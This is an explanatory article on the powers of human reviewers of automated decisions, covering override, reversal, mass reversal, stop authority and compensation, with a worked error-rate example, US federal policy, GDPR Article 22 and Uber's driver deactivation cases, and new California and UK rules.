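# The authority and remedies of a human reviewer of automated decisions

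## What a reviewer can be empowered to do

Public agencies, employers and online platforms use software to decide whether to pay a benefit, interview an applicant, close an account or take down a post. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces, whether or not a human signs it off. It is solely automated if no human took a meaningful part, and many data protection rules apply only to solely automated decisions. A reviewer is a person or body, inside or outside the organisation, that examines automated decisions. Governments often require one. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that demand human oversight or involvement of some kind. It is harder to settle what a reviewer may do about a mistake than to require a reviewer.

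Suppose a woman loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. The agency's software compares her claim with payroll records, finds wages for the same month and refuses her, but the wages belong to another woman with the same name. By the time an official opens her file and sees the mistake eleven weeks later, she has fallen behind on the rent and borrowed money at interest.

The official can presumably change the decision. But the software will apply the same matching rule to tomorrow's claims, it has probably already affected other people with common names, and a late benefit payment will not cover the interest on her loan. Each of these problems requires a different power, and an official who holds one may well lack the others. A power can be binding or only a recommendation that the organisation may decline, and it can apply to one case or to every case. A reviewer may also formally hold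 a power that nobody in the job could realistically use.

### From one file to the whole system

An override would have been enough if the official had seen the refusal before the letter went out. To override is to disregard or replace a system's output before it takes effect. An override applies to one case, and it is binding if the official's answer becomes the agency's decision. If a supervisor can restore the software's answer, the official has only given advice.

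Once the refusal has taken effect, the official needs a power of reversal to undo it. This takes more work because a refusal can lead to other decisions. Another office may have cut the woman's housing support because of it, and a reviewer who can edit only one record can't undo that cut.

Mass reversal undoes every decision affected by the same fault, including those nobody appealed. It requires finding the affected cases and deciding them again. An ordinary appeals officer has access only to a single file, so cannot search the database for those cases. A binding power of mass reversal is therefore of little use without access to the database or the authority to make someone else search it.

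None of this helps next month's claimants. To help them, the agency has to change either the decision protocol or the code. The decision protocol is the set of rules, thresholds and procedures that turn a system's output into a decision. The agency could require a matching date of birth as well as a name before it refuses anyone, or have staff telephone the claimant when the software finds wages. The software would still produce the same matches, but the agency would treat them differently. Changing the code means altering the software, which for a machine-learning system can include retraining the model. An agency that bought its system may be unable to do this alone. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A reviewer with complete authority over the deployer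 may have none over the provider, and can then do little about the code except order the agency to complain to its supplier.

Stop authority is the power to suspend a system while someone examines a suspected fault. It is valuable because a reviewer can use it before anyone has proved what went wrong. Suspending the system stops good decisions as well as bad ones, which is presumably why organisations hesitate to give this power to junior staff.

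A reviewer can also be empowered to grant a refund or compensation. A refund returns money or a benefit wrongly taken or withheld, here the eleven weeks of unemployment pay. Compensation covers further harm that the decision caused, such as the interest on the loan, lost income or distress. Once the decision is reversed, working out the refund takes little more than arithmetic. Compensation requires somebody to establish what harm the refusal caused, put a figure on it, and find a budget and a legal basis for paying. A reviewer with a binding power to reverse a decision may therefore have only an advisory power over compensation, or none.

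Finally, a reviewer can escalate a concern by passing it to a person or body with powers the reviewer lacks. The concern can be about one case or all of them. The recipient does not have to act on it, although a rule can require them to answer. Many reviewers have no other way to address a fault in the system behind the cases they review.

These powers work only if the reviewer also has practical authority, meaning the time, information, access and protection from reprisal needed to use them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a paper by researchers in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs causal power (an available action that would prevent the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the action), self-control (the ability to decide on the action and carry it through)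 and fitting intentions (actually wanting to reduce the risk). The amount of causal power needed varies with the setting. For software that ranks university applicants, the researchers think it might be enough that the person can disregard a ranking and forward the problem to the provider, which in the terms above is an override plus an escalation. They also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that the workplace ignores by default.

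Fear can prevent a reviewer from overriding a system as effectively as a broken override button. Crootof and colleagues describe a scoring algorithm for opioid prescriptions, whose maker insisted that a score was never meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis. Doctors could formally overrule it, but a doctor who did so risked prosecution for overprescribing to a patient whom the software had marked as high risk. There is also evidence that reviewers often defer to a system even when nobody threatens them, so a formal power to override seems to be a weak predictor of overrides.

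### Who the reviewer is

Reviewers come in three kinds, and the powers they hold tend to follow from where they stand.

Staff who check outputs before they take effect can override them. They see every case, including those of people who would never complain, so they are well placed to notice patterns such as repeated errors with common names. However, they usually have little time for each file. Under European data protection law, whether such a check counts as human involvement depends on the checker's "authority and competence" to change the decision.

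Staff who hear appeals act after a decision has been made, and the natural powers for them are to reverse it and refund money. They hear the claimant's side, which the checkers never do. But they see only the cases of people who appeal, and officers may not notice a pattern when a few appeals are spread among several of them.

Outside bodies differ considerably in what they can order, which depends on statute rather than on their independence. A tribunal typically decides the case in front of it, and the agency must obey. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies or companies, can often look well beyond the single case but in many systems can only make recommendations. A regulator may not be concerned with an individual case but may have statutory power to make the agency fix or halt the system.

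*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people work with aggregate data over days or weeks, and can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, or change the task and the organisation around it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. The paper's example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to mandate retraining, which is a quite unusual binding power over the system itself.

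The scheme is useful for separating interventions in one case from those that affect all cases. Gaube and colleagues measure oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the interventions they list are correcting, halting, flagging, escalating, retraining and redesigning. But the list leaves out compensation for people whom a decision has already harmed, as well as an appeals officer's main work.

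People who oversee an automated system at different levels need to share information. Crootof and colleagues point out that in a hospital, a doctor may notice one error, the head of a practice may notice a pattern of errors over many uses, and the administration may have to decide when staff should use the algorithm and who should use it. They suggest building the software to process each of these inputs differently. Many benefit systems would improve if an official could record an error such as "wrong person, same name" in a field that somebody else reads.

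### Fifty thousand decisions

A worked example shows how much depends on reach. The figures are invented, and chosen to be easy to follow.

A system makes 50,000 decisions in a year, and 5,000 of them wrongly disadvantage the person concerned. Of the people wronged, 4% (200) appeal, and reviewers correct 90% (180) of those decisions. That leaves 4,820 wrong decisions in force, or 96.4% of the errors.

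Making reviewers more accurate would barely reduce the number of errors left. Even if they never made a mistake, they would correct only the 200 errors that are appealed, and 4,800 (96%) would remain. Tripling the appeal rate to 12% would help somewhat, as 600 appeals would lead to 540 corrections and leave 4,460 errors (89.2%). These percentages do not depend on the total number of decisions. If *a* is the share of wronged people who appeal and *c* is the share of those appeals that reviewers get right, the share of errors left is 1 − *ac*. When *a* is 0.04, that share cannot fall below 96%, whatever the value of *c*.

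Suppose the reviewer can also order a search for all similar cases. Let *s* be the share of errors that come from the fault the reviewer has found, and *f* the share of the remaining errors from that fault that the search finds and the agency corrects. If appeals are spread evenly across the different faults, the share of errors left is (1 − *ac*)(1 − *sf*).

| What happens | Errors corrected | Errors left | Share left |
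|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers correct appealed cases only | 180 | 4,820 | 96.4% |
| Search for a fault behind 60% of errors finds three quarters of the remaining cases | 2,349 | 2,651 | 53.0% |
| Search for the same fault finds every remaining case | 3,072 | 1,928 | 38.6% |
| One fault lies behind all errors and the search finds 90% of the remaining cases | 4,518 | 482 | 9.6% |
| One fault lies behind all errors and the search finds every remaining case | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

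Even the mediocre search in the second row does far more than any plausible improvement in appeals. Appeals alone would match it only if about 52% of the people wronged appealed.

The table makes mass reversal look more effective than it is, for two reasons. First, it assumes that errors share a cause which a reviewer can describe precisely enough to search for, such as a name-matching fault. If the errors are 5,000 unrelated slips, *s* is close to zero and the search achieves almost nothing. Second, the table ignores the correct refusals that a search will return along with the wrong ones. If a search returns 4,000 files, reversing all of them at once is quick but pays people who were not entitled. Reading each for half an hour takes 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one official. A reviewer who can order the search but not the staff to carry it out may therefore achieve very little.

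The search corrects only past errors. If nobody changes the protocol or the code, the next 50,000 decisions will contain another 5,000 errors. If the agency removes the fault behind 60% of them, 2,000 remain. Stop authority lets the reviewer suspend the system until the fault is fixed. An investigation that lasts three months while the system keeps running adds about 1,250 wrong decisions. Suspending the system prevents those, but it also delays about 11,250 correct ones unless staff can take over by hand. Whether suspension is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong decision does compared with a late one, which a reviewer who sees only a single file is poorly placed to judge.

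### What the human is there for

Laws that call for a human reviewer seldom specify which of these powers the person should have. Crootof and colleagues think the problem begins earlier, because policymakers rarely explain what they want the human to do. They identify nine roles, which can overlap in one person, and for a few of them they specify what the person must be able to do. Someone meant to correct errors must be able to change the result, while someone meant to justify decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them but no power to change them. A "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame, may need no power at all. The other entries in the right-hand column below are inferences from their descriptions of the roles.

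| Role | Purpose | Powers it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit general rules to unusual cases, counter bias | Override or reversal; for bias, also changes to the protocol or code |
| Resilience | Take over or shut down when the system fails | Stop authority and a manual fallback |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can accept or contest | Access to the grounds of the decision |
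| Dignitary | Treat the person as more than a data record | Time to listen; reversal, if listening is to matter |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Final say, with the information and time to use it; none for a liability sponge |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | None |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Power to withhold approval |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | None |
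| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Access to enter and explain information; escalation |

If a rule requires only "a human", an organisation can satisfy it with any row of this table. The result can be someone like the Department of Motor Vehicles clerk, an example Crootof and colleagues borrow from earlier scholarship, who answers every complaint with "that's all the computer will let me do." The clerk is an interface and perhaps a liability sponge, though the public may believe the clerk is a corrector.

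No row calls for mass reversal or compensation either. This is partly because the three scholars define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision. They use this definition because lawmakers tend to think that way, but criticise it at length for overlooking the people who design the system, choose its data and set its thresholds. Correcting a fault across 50,000 decisions is work for those people, or for someone who can give them orders. The scholars recommend regulating the whole system instead of relying on the one person inside it.

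### The 2022 Blueprint

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2022, was an early official attempt to combine several of these powers. Under the last of its five principles, people should have timely human consideration and remedy, through "a fallback and escalation process", when an automated system fails, makes an error or has effects they want to contest.

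A reviewer's decision can fail to take effect throughout an automated system. When a human overrules the system, the document says the organisation should enter the new decision in all the system's components, reverse the effects of the old one and add safeguards against the same error in future. In the terms above, these are a reversal, at least the start of a refund, and a change to the protocol or the code. In one of the document's cases, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation herself, but the doctors were afraid to override the system and she went without pain relief.

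The passage is incomplete as a list of remedies because it does not provide for compensation or for finding other people whom the same error has already hurt. It describes how an organisation should operate, but does not give any particular reviewer the power to order these remedies. The passage comes from a white paper, which was not binding on anyone.

Parts of the Blueprint became binding inside the federal government for a while. Friedler, who co-wrote the Blueprint, and Selbst describe how in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025). In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets internal policy for federal agencies, to draw on the Blueprint when it wrote minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB did so in March 2024, sometimes using the Blueprint's own phrases. President Trump revoked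 the order in January 2025, and OMB replaced its memo that April.

The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), still requires agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies must also discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices. Friedler and Selbst note that the memo dropped the duties to notify people whom a decision harms and to let them opt out. The loss of notice matters for the arithmetic above, because people who do not know that software was involved are less likely to challenge what it did. The duty to discontinue falls on the agency and gives the official who hears an appeal no authority to stop the system. The agency's chief AI officer may also waive individual practices after a written risk assessment.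 The memo creates no rights for the public and covers only federal agencies. American states run unemployment insurance, so the memo would probably not help the woman with the common name.

The Blueprint is now in an online archive of the Biden White House, marked as historical material. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025), a response to the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, still presents adopting the Blueprint as an option for the administration.

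## Uber's driver deactivations: when a human check counts as a review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to a human reviewer in some circumstances. Neither the Blueprint nor the OMB memos gave the public such a right. One of the longest disputes about Article 22 concerns drivers for Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber used software to look for signs of fraud and for low passenger ratings, and drivers flagged by the software could lose their accounts and their income from Uber. The company maintained that its staff reviewed such cases. Dutch judges and the Dutch data protection authority had to decide whether what the staff did counted as a review.

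### How Article 22 works

Article 22 covers decisions about a person based solely on automated processing, including profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's behaviour, reliability or other traits. The decision must also have a legal effect on the person, such as the refusal of a benefit, or affect them in a similarly significant way. Closing the account through which somebody earns a living is a fairly clear case of the latter.

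When a decision meets both conditions, the organisation may not leave it to software unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 is worded as an individual right, but regulators treat it as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

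A human can therefore be involved before or after the decision takes effect. If someone takes a meaningful part beforehand, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Human intervention afterwards, at the request of the person affected, is one of the safeguards required when a solely automated decision is based on a contract or consent.

Article 22 requires the organisation to appoint reviewers and give them authority. It does not itself give reviewers the power to override or reverse a decision, so an Uber employee who believes a driver is innocent cannot use it to make Uber keep the account open. The article also deals with one decision at a time and does not require the organisation to look for other people harmed by the same fault.

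If an organisation carries out a proper human check before every decision, Article 22 does not apply, and neither does its right to contest. If a well-trained employee reads the file carefully and still closes the wrong driver's account, the driver has no claim under Article 22 to a second look. Other parts of the GDPR would still let the driver see the underlying data and have it corrected, but whether the driver can contest the decision under Article 22 depends on what counts as a proper check.

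The Court of Justice of the EU blocked one way of avoiding the article in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that, under the ruling, producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies on it decisively. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have argued that it only supplied a number, and the lender could have argued that one of its staff had signed the refusal.

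### Authority and competence

The test for a proper check comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in February 2018. Human involvement counts only if it comes from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". That person should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's profiles without any real influence on the result, but not if the employee treats the output as a recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding.

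The AEPD divides the test into parts, the first of which is whether the reviewer has the formal authority to change the outcome. In its example, a prison officer handling a parole case lacks that authority, because the officer can change neither the software's prediction of reoffending nor the judge's decision based on it, and only enforces that decision. Reviewers also need training in the subject and in the system's limits, so only a specialist in the relevant field can dispute an automated diagnosis.

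The agency considers independence separately. An employer may cap how many decisions a reviewer can dispute, or penalize reviewers for disputing them. Heavy spending on a system can discourage staff from questioning it, and reviewers may defer to the system out of habit.

Finally, the reviewer needs the means to act. The procedure must allow the reviewer to intervene before the decision reaches the person, which may be impossible if software turns a passenger away from a flight that is about to leave. The reviewer also needs the data behind the result, tools to analyse it, and enough time. Someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day would have to read 21 pages a minute, which the agency considers generally unfeasible.

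The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, discussed pressure in more detail in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft describes Polish employment offices that introduced software to profile jobseekers. The staff handbook stated that the system recorded every correction, and a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the software. The draft advises letting reviewers overrule the system without punishing them for mistakes, while still checking the quality of their work. In another example, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has ever told the manager how to change the record.

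Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a check meets this standard. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests counting how often reviewers reject the software's result, but only as a starting point. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. The regulator also suggests that the organisation insert results it knows to be wrong and see whether reviewers catch them, which helps distinguish the two cases.

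None of this obliges an organisation to run such tests. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Dutch authority's July announcement of the final guidance, presents it as practical help for organisations. The guidance does not settle when a decision affects somebody "significantly", which matters a good deal for short suspensions.

### Six drivers and a default judgment

Four Dutch decisions on Uber's deactivations ordered quite different things for the drivers.

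| Decision | Accounts | Information | Money for drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| District Court of Amsterdam, February 2021 (public in April) | Reactivation of six drivers within a week | None | €100,474 in damages, plus up to €50,000 if Uber delayed |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, April 2023 | None | Reasons for deactivation, including the factors used and their weights | None unless Uber disobeyed |
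| District Court of Amsterdam, October 2023 | None | The same information, still outstanding | €584,000 in penalties for two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day |
| Dutch data protection authority, August 2026 | None | None | None; the fine of €824,990,000 goes to the state |

The first order was the most generous to the drivers. The court annulled their deactivations, which it found were solely automated decisions with significant effects, and told Uber to undo them within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Five of the drivers were British and one was Dutch (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate drivers wrongly accused of fraudulent activity*). Uber would owe €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000. In the terms used for the woman with the common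 name, the drivers had won both a binding reversal and compensation.

However, the judges gave judgment by default on 24 February because Uber had not appeared in court. The judgment became public on 14 April. Uber said that it had learned of the proceedings only the week before, and blamed the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which had brought the case, for not following the correct procedure. In Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, a spokesperson complained that the judgment was "automatic and not considered". The drivers had made much the same complaint about their deactivations.

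Uber applied to have the judgment set aside. On the day the judgment became public, the union said Uber had neither reinstated the drivers nor paid them, according to Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*. It is unclear whether any of the six drivers regained an account through the order. The order carried only a small threat, because the daily penalty would have reached its maximum after ten days.

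The default judgment is a weak precedent on human review because the court had seen no evidence about Uber's reviewers. A few weeks later, in March 2021, the same court heard Uber's side of a similar dispute. It ordered the company to give two drivers accused of fraud access to data, but accepted that humans had taken part in the decisions.

### The team in Krakow

Drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding about human involvement. Its decision is the most useful of the rulings on what a reviewer has to do, because the judges examined an actual team. Uber said that one or more members of a Risk team in Krakow, Poland, manually investigated every case in which its software signalled possible fraud.

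The court was not convinced that the human check was "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to *April 2023*, a case summary from the labour-market data foundation WageIndicator, Uber had sent the drivers a notice that they had committed fraud, but nobody had contacted them personally or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and then used that conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent.

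The court's reported reasoning depends on what Uber could prove, not on whether the Krakow staff had formal authority to clear a driver. They may have had it, but a company whose reviewers regularly reject the software's flags should be able to produce some examples of this, and Uber produced none that persuaded the court. Organisations therefore have a practical reason to count overrides, apart from any guidance.

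Uber's failure to speak to the drivers also seems to have counted against it. The ruling does not appear to make a conversation compulsory, and a competent investigator can sometimes confirm fraud from trip records alone. But a driver can supply facts that the records lack, such as a closed road that explains a detour. A reviewer who looks only at what the software has already processed is likely to repeat its mistake.

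Because the decisions were solely automated, the drivers had a right to an explanation. Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola, argued that information about their fraud detection was a trade secret and that disclosing it would help people avoid detection. The court found it disproportionate to withhold the information, given how badly an unexplained dismissal affects a worker. This account comes from Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer on some aspects of the case.

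The drivers had asked for information in this case, and the ruling required Uber to disclose which factors went into the decisions and how much each counted at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons and challenge them. The ruling did not reopen anyone's account, so a driver who wanted to drive for Uber again would have had to use the explanation in a further dispute.

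### €584,000 for not explaining

Uber's response to the order led to another case, which the union ADCU describes in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had sent two drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal, more detail about the human review that followed the software's decision, but the Court of Appeal had already dismissed that review as symbolic. Uber had disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic, and it argued again that the decisions had not been automated.

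On 5 October 2023 the District Court of Amsterdam rejected these arguments. A Dutch court can attach a periodic penalty to its orders, which a party owes for each day it disobeys. Uber owed €584,000, which corresponds to 146 days at €4,000 a day. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by an EU agency, gives the same figures. The judge considered the penalty a sufficient incentive to comply and refused to cap it. The judge also thought that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

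The court based the large penalty Uber owed the two drivers on how long the company delayed sending them a proper explanation. The money did not compensate them for losing their work. If Uber had sent the explanation on time, they would have received no penalty money, however much income they had lost.

### The 2026 fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, the Dutch authority led the investigation under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", in which one national regulator handles a cross-border case and consults the others. The complaint led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions*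 (2026).

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. The conduct dated from 2018 to 2022. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or if customer reviews were too low. If the low reviews persisted, it deactivated the account permanently.

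CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, whereas the Court of Appeal found in 2023 that Uber's staff played only a symbolic part. For suspected fraud, the fine concerns temporary deactivations, which no human reviewed, so the authority did not have to assess a reviewer's work. The fine therefore shows that omitting human review can be very expensive, but adds little about how good that review must be.

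Uber disputes part of the finding. In Sterling's August 2026 Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations. It added that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies included human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated over low ratings in 2021.

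The claim about permanent deactivations is a factual dispute, and Uber would need records showing who made each decision. The availability of human review is a weaker defence for the temporary ones, because a person who restores an account the next day is reversing a decision that software made alone, and the driver has still lost a day's income. Under Article 22, such a review is a safeguard for when an exception already applies, and offering one does not create an exception. Uber's point that suspensions were brief is more promising, since a very short one might not be "significant", but the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, stressed that drivers lost all income from one moment to the next. The figure of 126 drivers covers only one year and one ground for deactivation, so it is a poor guide to how many people the software suspended.

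Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 there was still no final ruling, so the fine may well change. The trade publication PPC Land puts it at about 46% of the legal maximum, which is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to an analysis PPC Land cites, courts have annulled or companies are contesting close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

### Fines and damages

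If Uber loses its appeal, the fine will go to the Dutch state and none of it to the 171 drivers. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can fine an organisation and order it to change or stop its processing. The Krakow team had no such binding powers over the whole system. But an authority cannot award damages. Uber had already stopped the unlawful practices by the time the board published its notice, so for current drivers the main effect of the fine is presumably to discourage Uber from resuming them.

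Drivers who want compensation have to claim it in court under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles anyone who has suffered damage because of an infringement to compensation from the organisation responsible. The damage can be material, such as fares lost during a suspension, or non-material, such as distress. The claimant has to show an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that an infringement alone is not enough, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. An organisation avoids liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

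A finding that Uber broke Article 22 would therefore help a driver with only part of the claim. The driver would still have to calculate the lost earnings, probably minus any income from other work, and show that a lawful human decision would not have closed the account anyway. That last point could be difficult for a driver with persistently low ratings.

Compensation for the drivers would probably be far smaller than the fine. The 2021 default judgment awarded six drivers an average of about €16,700 each in damages. As an illustration, if all 171 French complainants received that much, the total would be about €2.9 million, or roughly 0.35% of the fine. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The drivers whose complaint led to the investigation would need this second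 set of proceedings to be compensated, more than six years after the first began.

Many people never complain. PPC Land reports on a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in when software decides about them.

### The Digital Omnibus

Article 22 has not changed so far, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also make clear that an organisation can leave a decision to software even if a human could have made it. At present, a driver can argue that the contract exception does not cover an automated suspension because an employee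 could have looked at the case first, so the automation was not "necessary" for the contract. The Commission's wording would undercut that argument.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, found that the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, had apparently removed the change from its first compromise text. The governments kept revising that text until the autumn, so the assessment does not show what their final position means for Article 22.

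The EU Council agreed that position on 21 October 2026, but it is a mandate for negotiations and not yet law, as Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can start only after that. Britain, where most of the drivers in the 2021 case worked, has already replaced Article 22 with its own rules. Drivers in the EU will also be covered by the Platform Work Directive, which allows only a human to close a platform worker's account.

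## California and the United Kingdom: reviewers empowered to overturn one decision

The British drivers who sued Uber relied on Article 22 of the GDPR. A driver in Britain who loses an account today must rely on different rules, which took effect in February 2026 and let companies automate more decisions as long as a human is available afterwards. California has set out one kind of human reviewer in privacy regulations that businesses must follow by January 2027, and another in a law on dismissals that applies from July 2027. Unlike Article 22, the privacy regulations state what the reviewer must know, read and be able to change. Under all three sets of rules, the reviewer deals with one person's decision at a time.

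### An appeal in place of an opt-out

The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), cover "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning software that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules apply when a business uses such software for a significant decision, one that gives or denies somebody financial services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. Employees and job applicants count as consumers. Government agencies do not count as businesses, so the woman who was refused unemployment benefit could not use these rules.

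By default, section 7221 requires a business to let people opt out of the software, but a business is exempt if it offers an appeal to "a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision". The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the software's output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to changing the decision, and consider whatever the consumer sends in support of the appeal. The reviewer must also have authority to change the decision based on this analysis.

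Section 7221 gives the reviewer binding power to reverse the decision. It also addresses one of the Amsterdam judges' complaints about Uber's team in Krakow, because a reviewer who ignored a driver's account would not comply with the section. However, it does not require the reviewer to be independent of the people who run the software. It forbids retaliation against consumers who opt out, but does not protect a reviewer whose manager thinks too many appeals succeed.

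An appeal is usually cheaper for the business than an opt-out. In an example with hypothetical figures, a lender's software decides 10,000 applications a year and refuses 2,000. If 5% of applicants opt out, staff have to decide 500 applications by hand, most of which the software would probably have approved. If the lender offers an appeal instead and 4% of refused applicants use it, staff review 80 applications. The lender also avoids running a separate process for people who opt out. But applicants can't keep the software out of the decision, and nobody has to look at their case until the software has refused them.

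The business must tell people about the appeal before it uses the software on them, and appealing must require minimal steps. A business that already uses such software for significant decisions has until 1 January 2027 to comply. One that starts later must comply from the first day of use.

A business that uses software to assess whether applicants could do a job need not offer them an opt-out or an appeal, provided that the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Similar exceptions cover college admissions and the allocation of work and pay. An applicant rejected by a CV-screening program may therefore have no right to a human reviewer under these regulations, but an employee dismissed by software has a right to an opt-out or an appeal.

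As under Article 22, the rules do not apply if a person properly checks the decision beforehand. That person must understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in comments on an earlier draft that the opt-out should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement, and the final text has that limit.

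### Corroborating a dismissal

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, brings in a human reviewer earlier, before an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to its sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions.

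An employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision with additional information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files, as Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) explains. The worker must receive written notice that the employer primarily used AI, a description of the data involved, and a human contact, who only has to be able to explain the decision further.

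According to a California Legislature analysis from before the bill's final passage, the employer must direct the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, which may draw on the worker's output and on interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the system's output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the worker.

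If that last rule remained in the signed law, a reviewer's finding that the output is wrong legally binds the employer. But the finding only removes the output from the decision. The employer can presumably still dismiss the worker on other grounds, and the rule gives the reviewer no power to save the job or change the system that produced the score.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) objects that the scoring and monitoring systems stay on and a person need only look at the output and agree with it. Its example is an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 an Amazon lawyer wrote to the National Labor Relations Board that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the process.

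The objection is a little unfair, since SB 947 would require more than the ability to override a decision. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) describes a duty to verify the decision independently, using information from outside the system. But such information may still depend on the system. Suppose a worker's scanner keeps losing its connection, so her recorded rate falls. If her manager looked at that rate before writing her evaluation, the evaluation will agree with the software, and so will any warning in her personnel file. A colleague could tell the reviewer about the scanner, but the legislative analysis lists interviews as only one of several possible sources.

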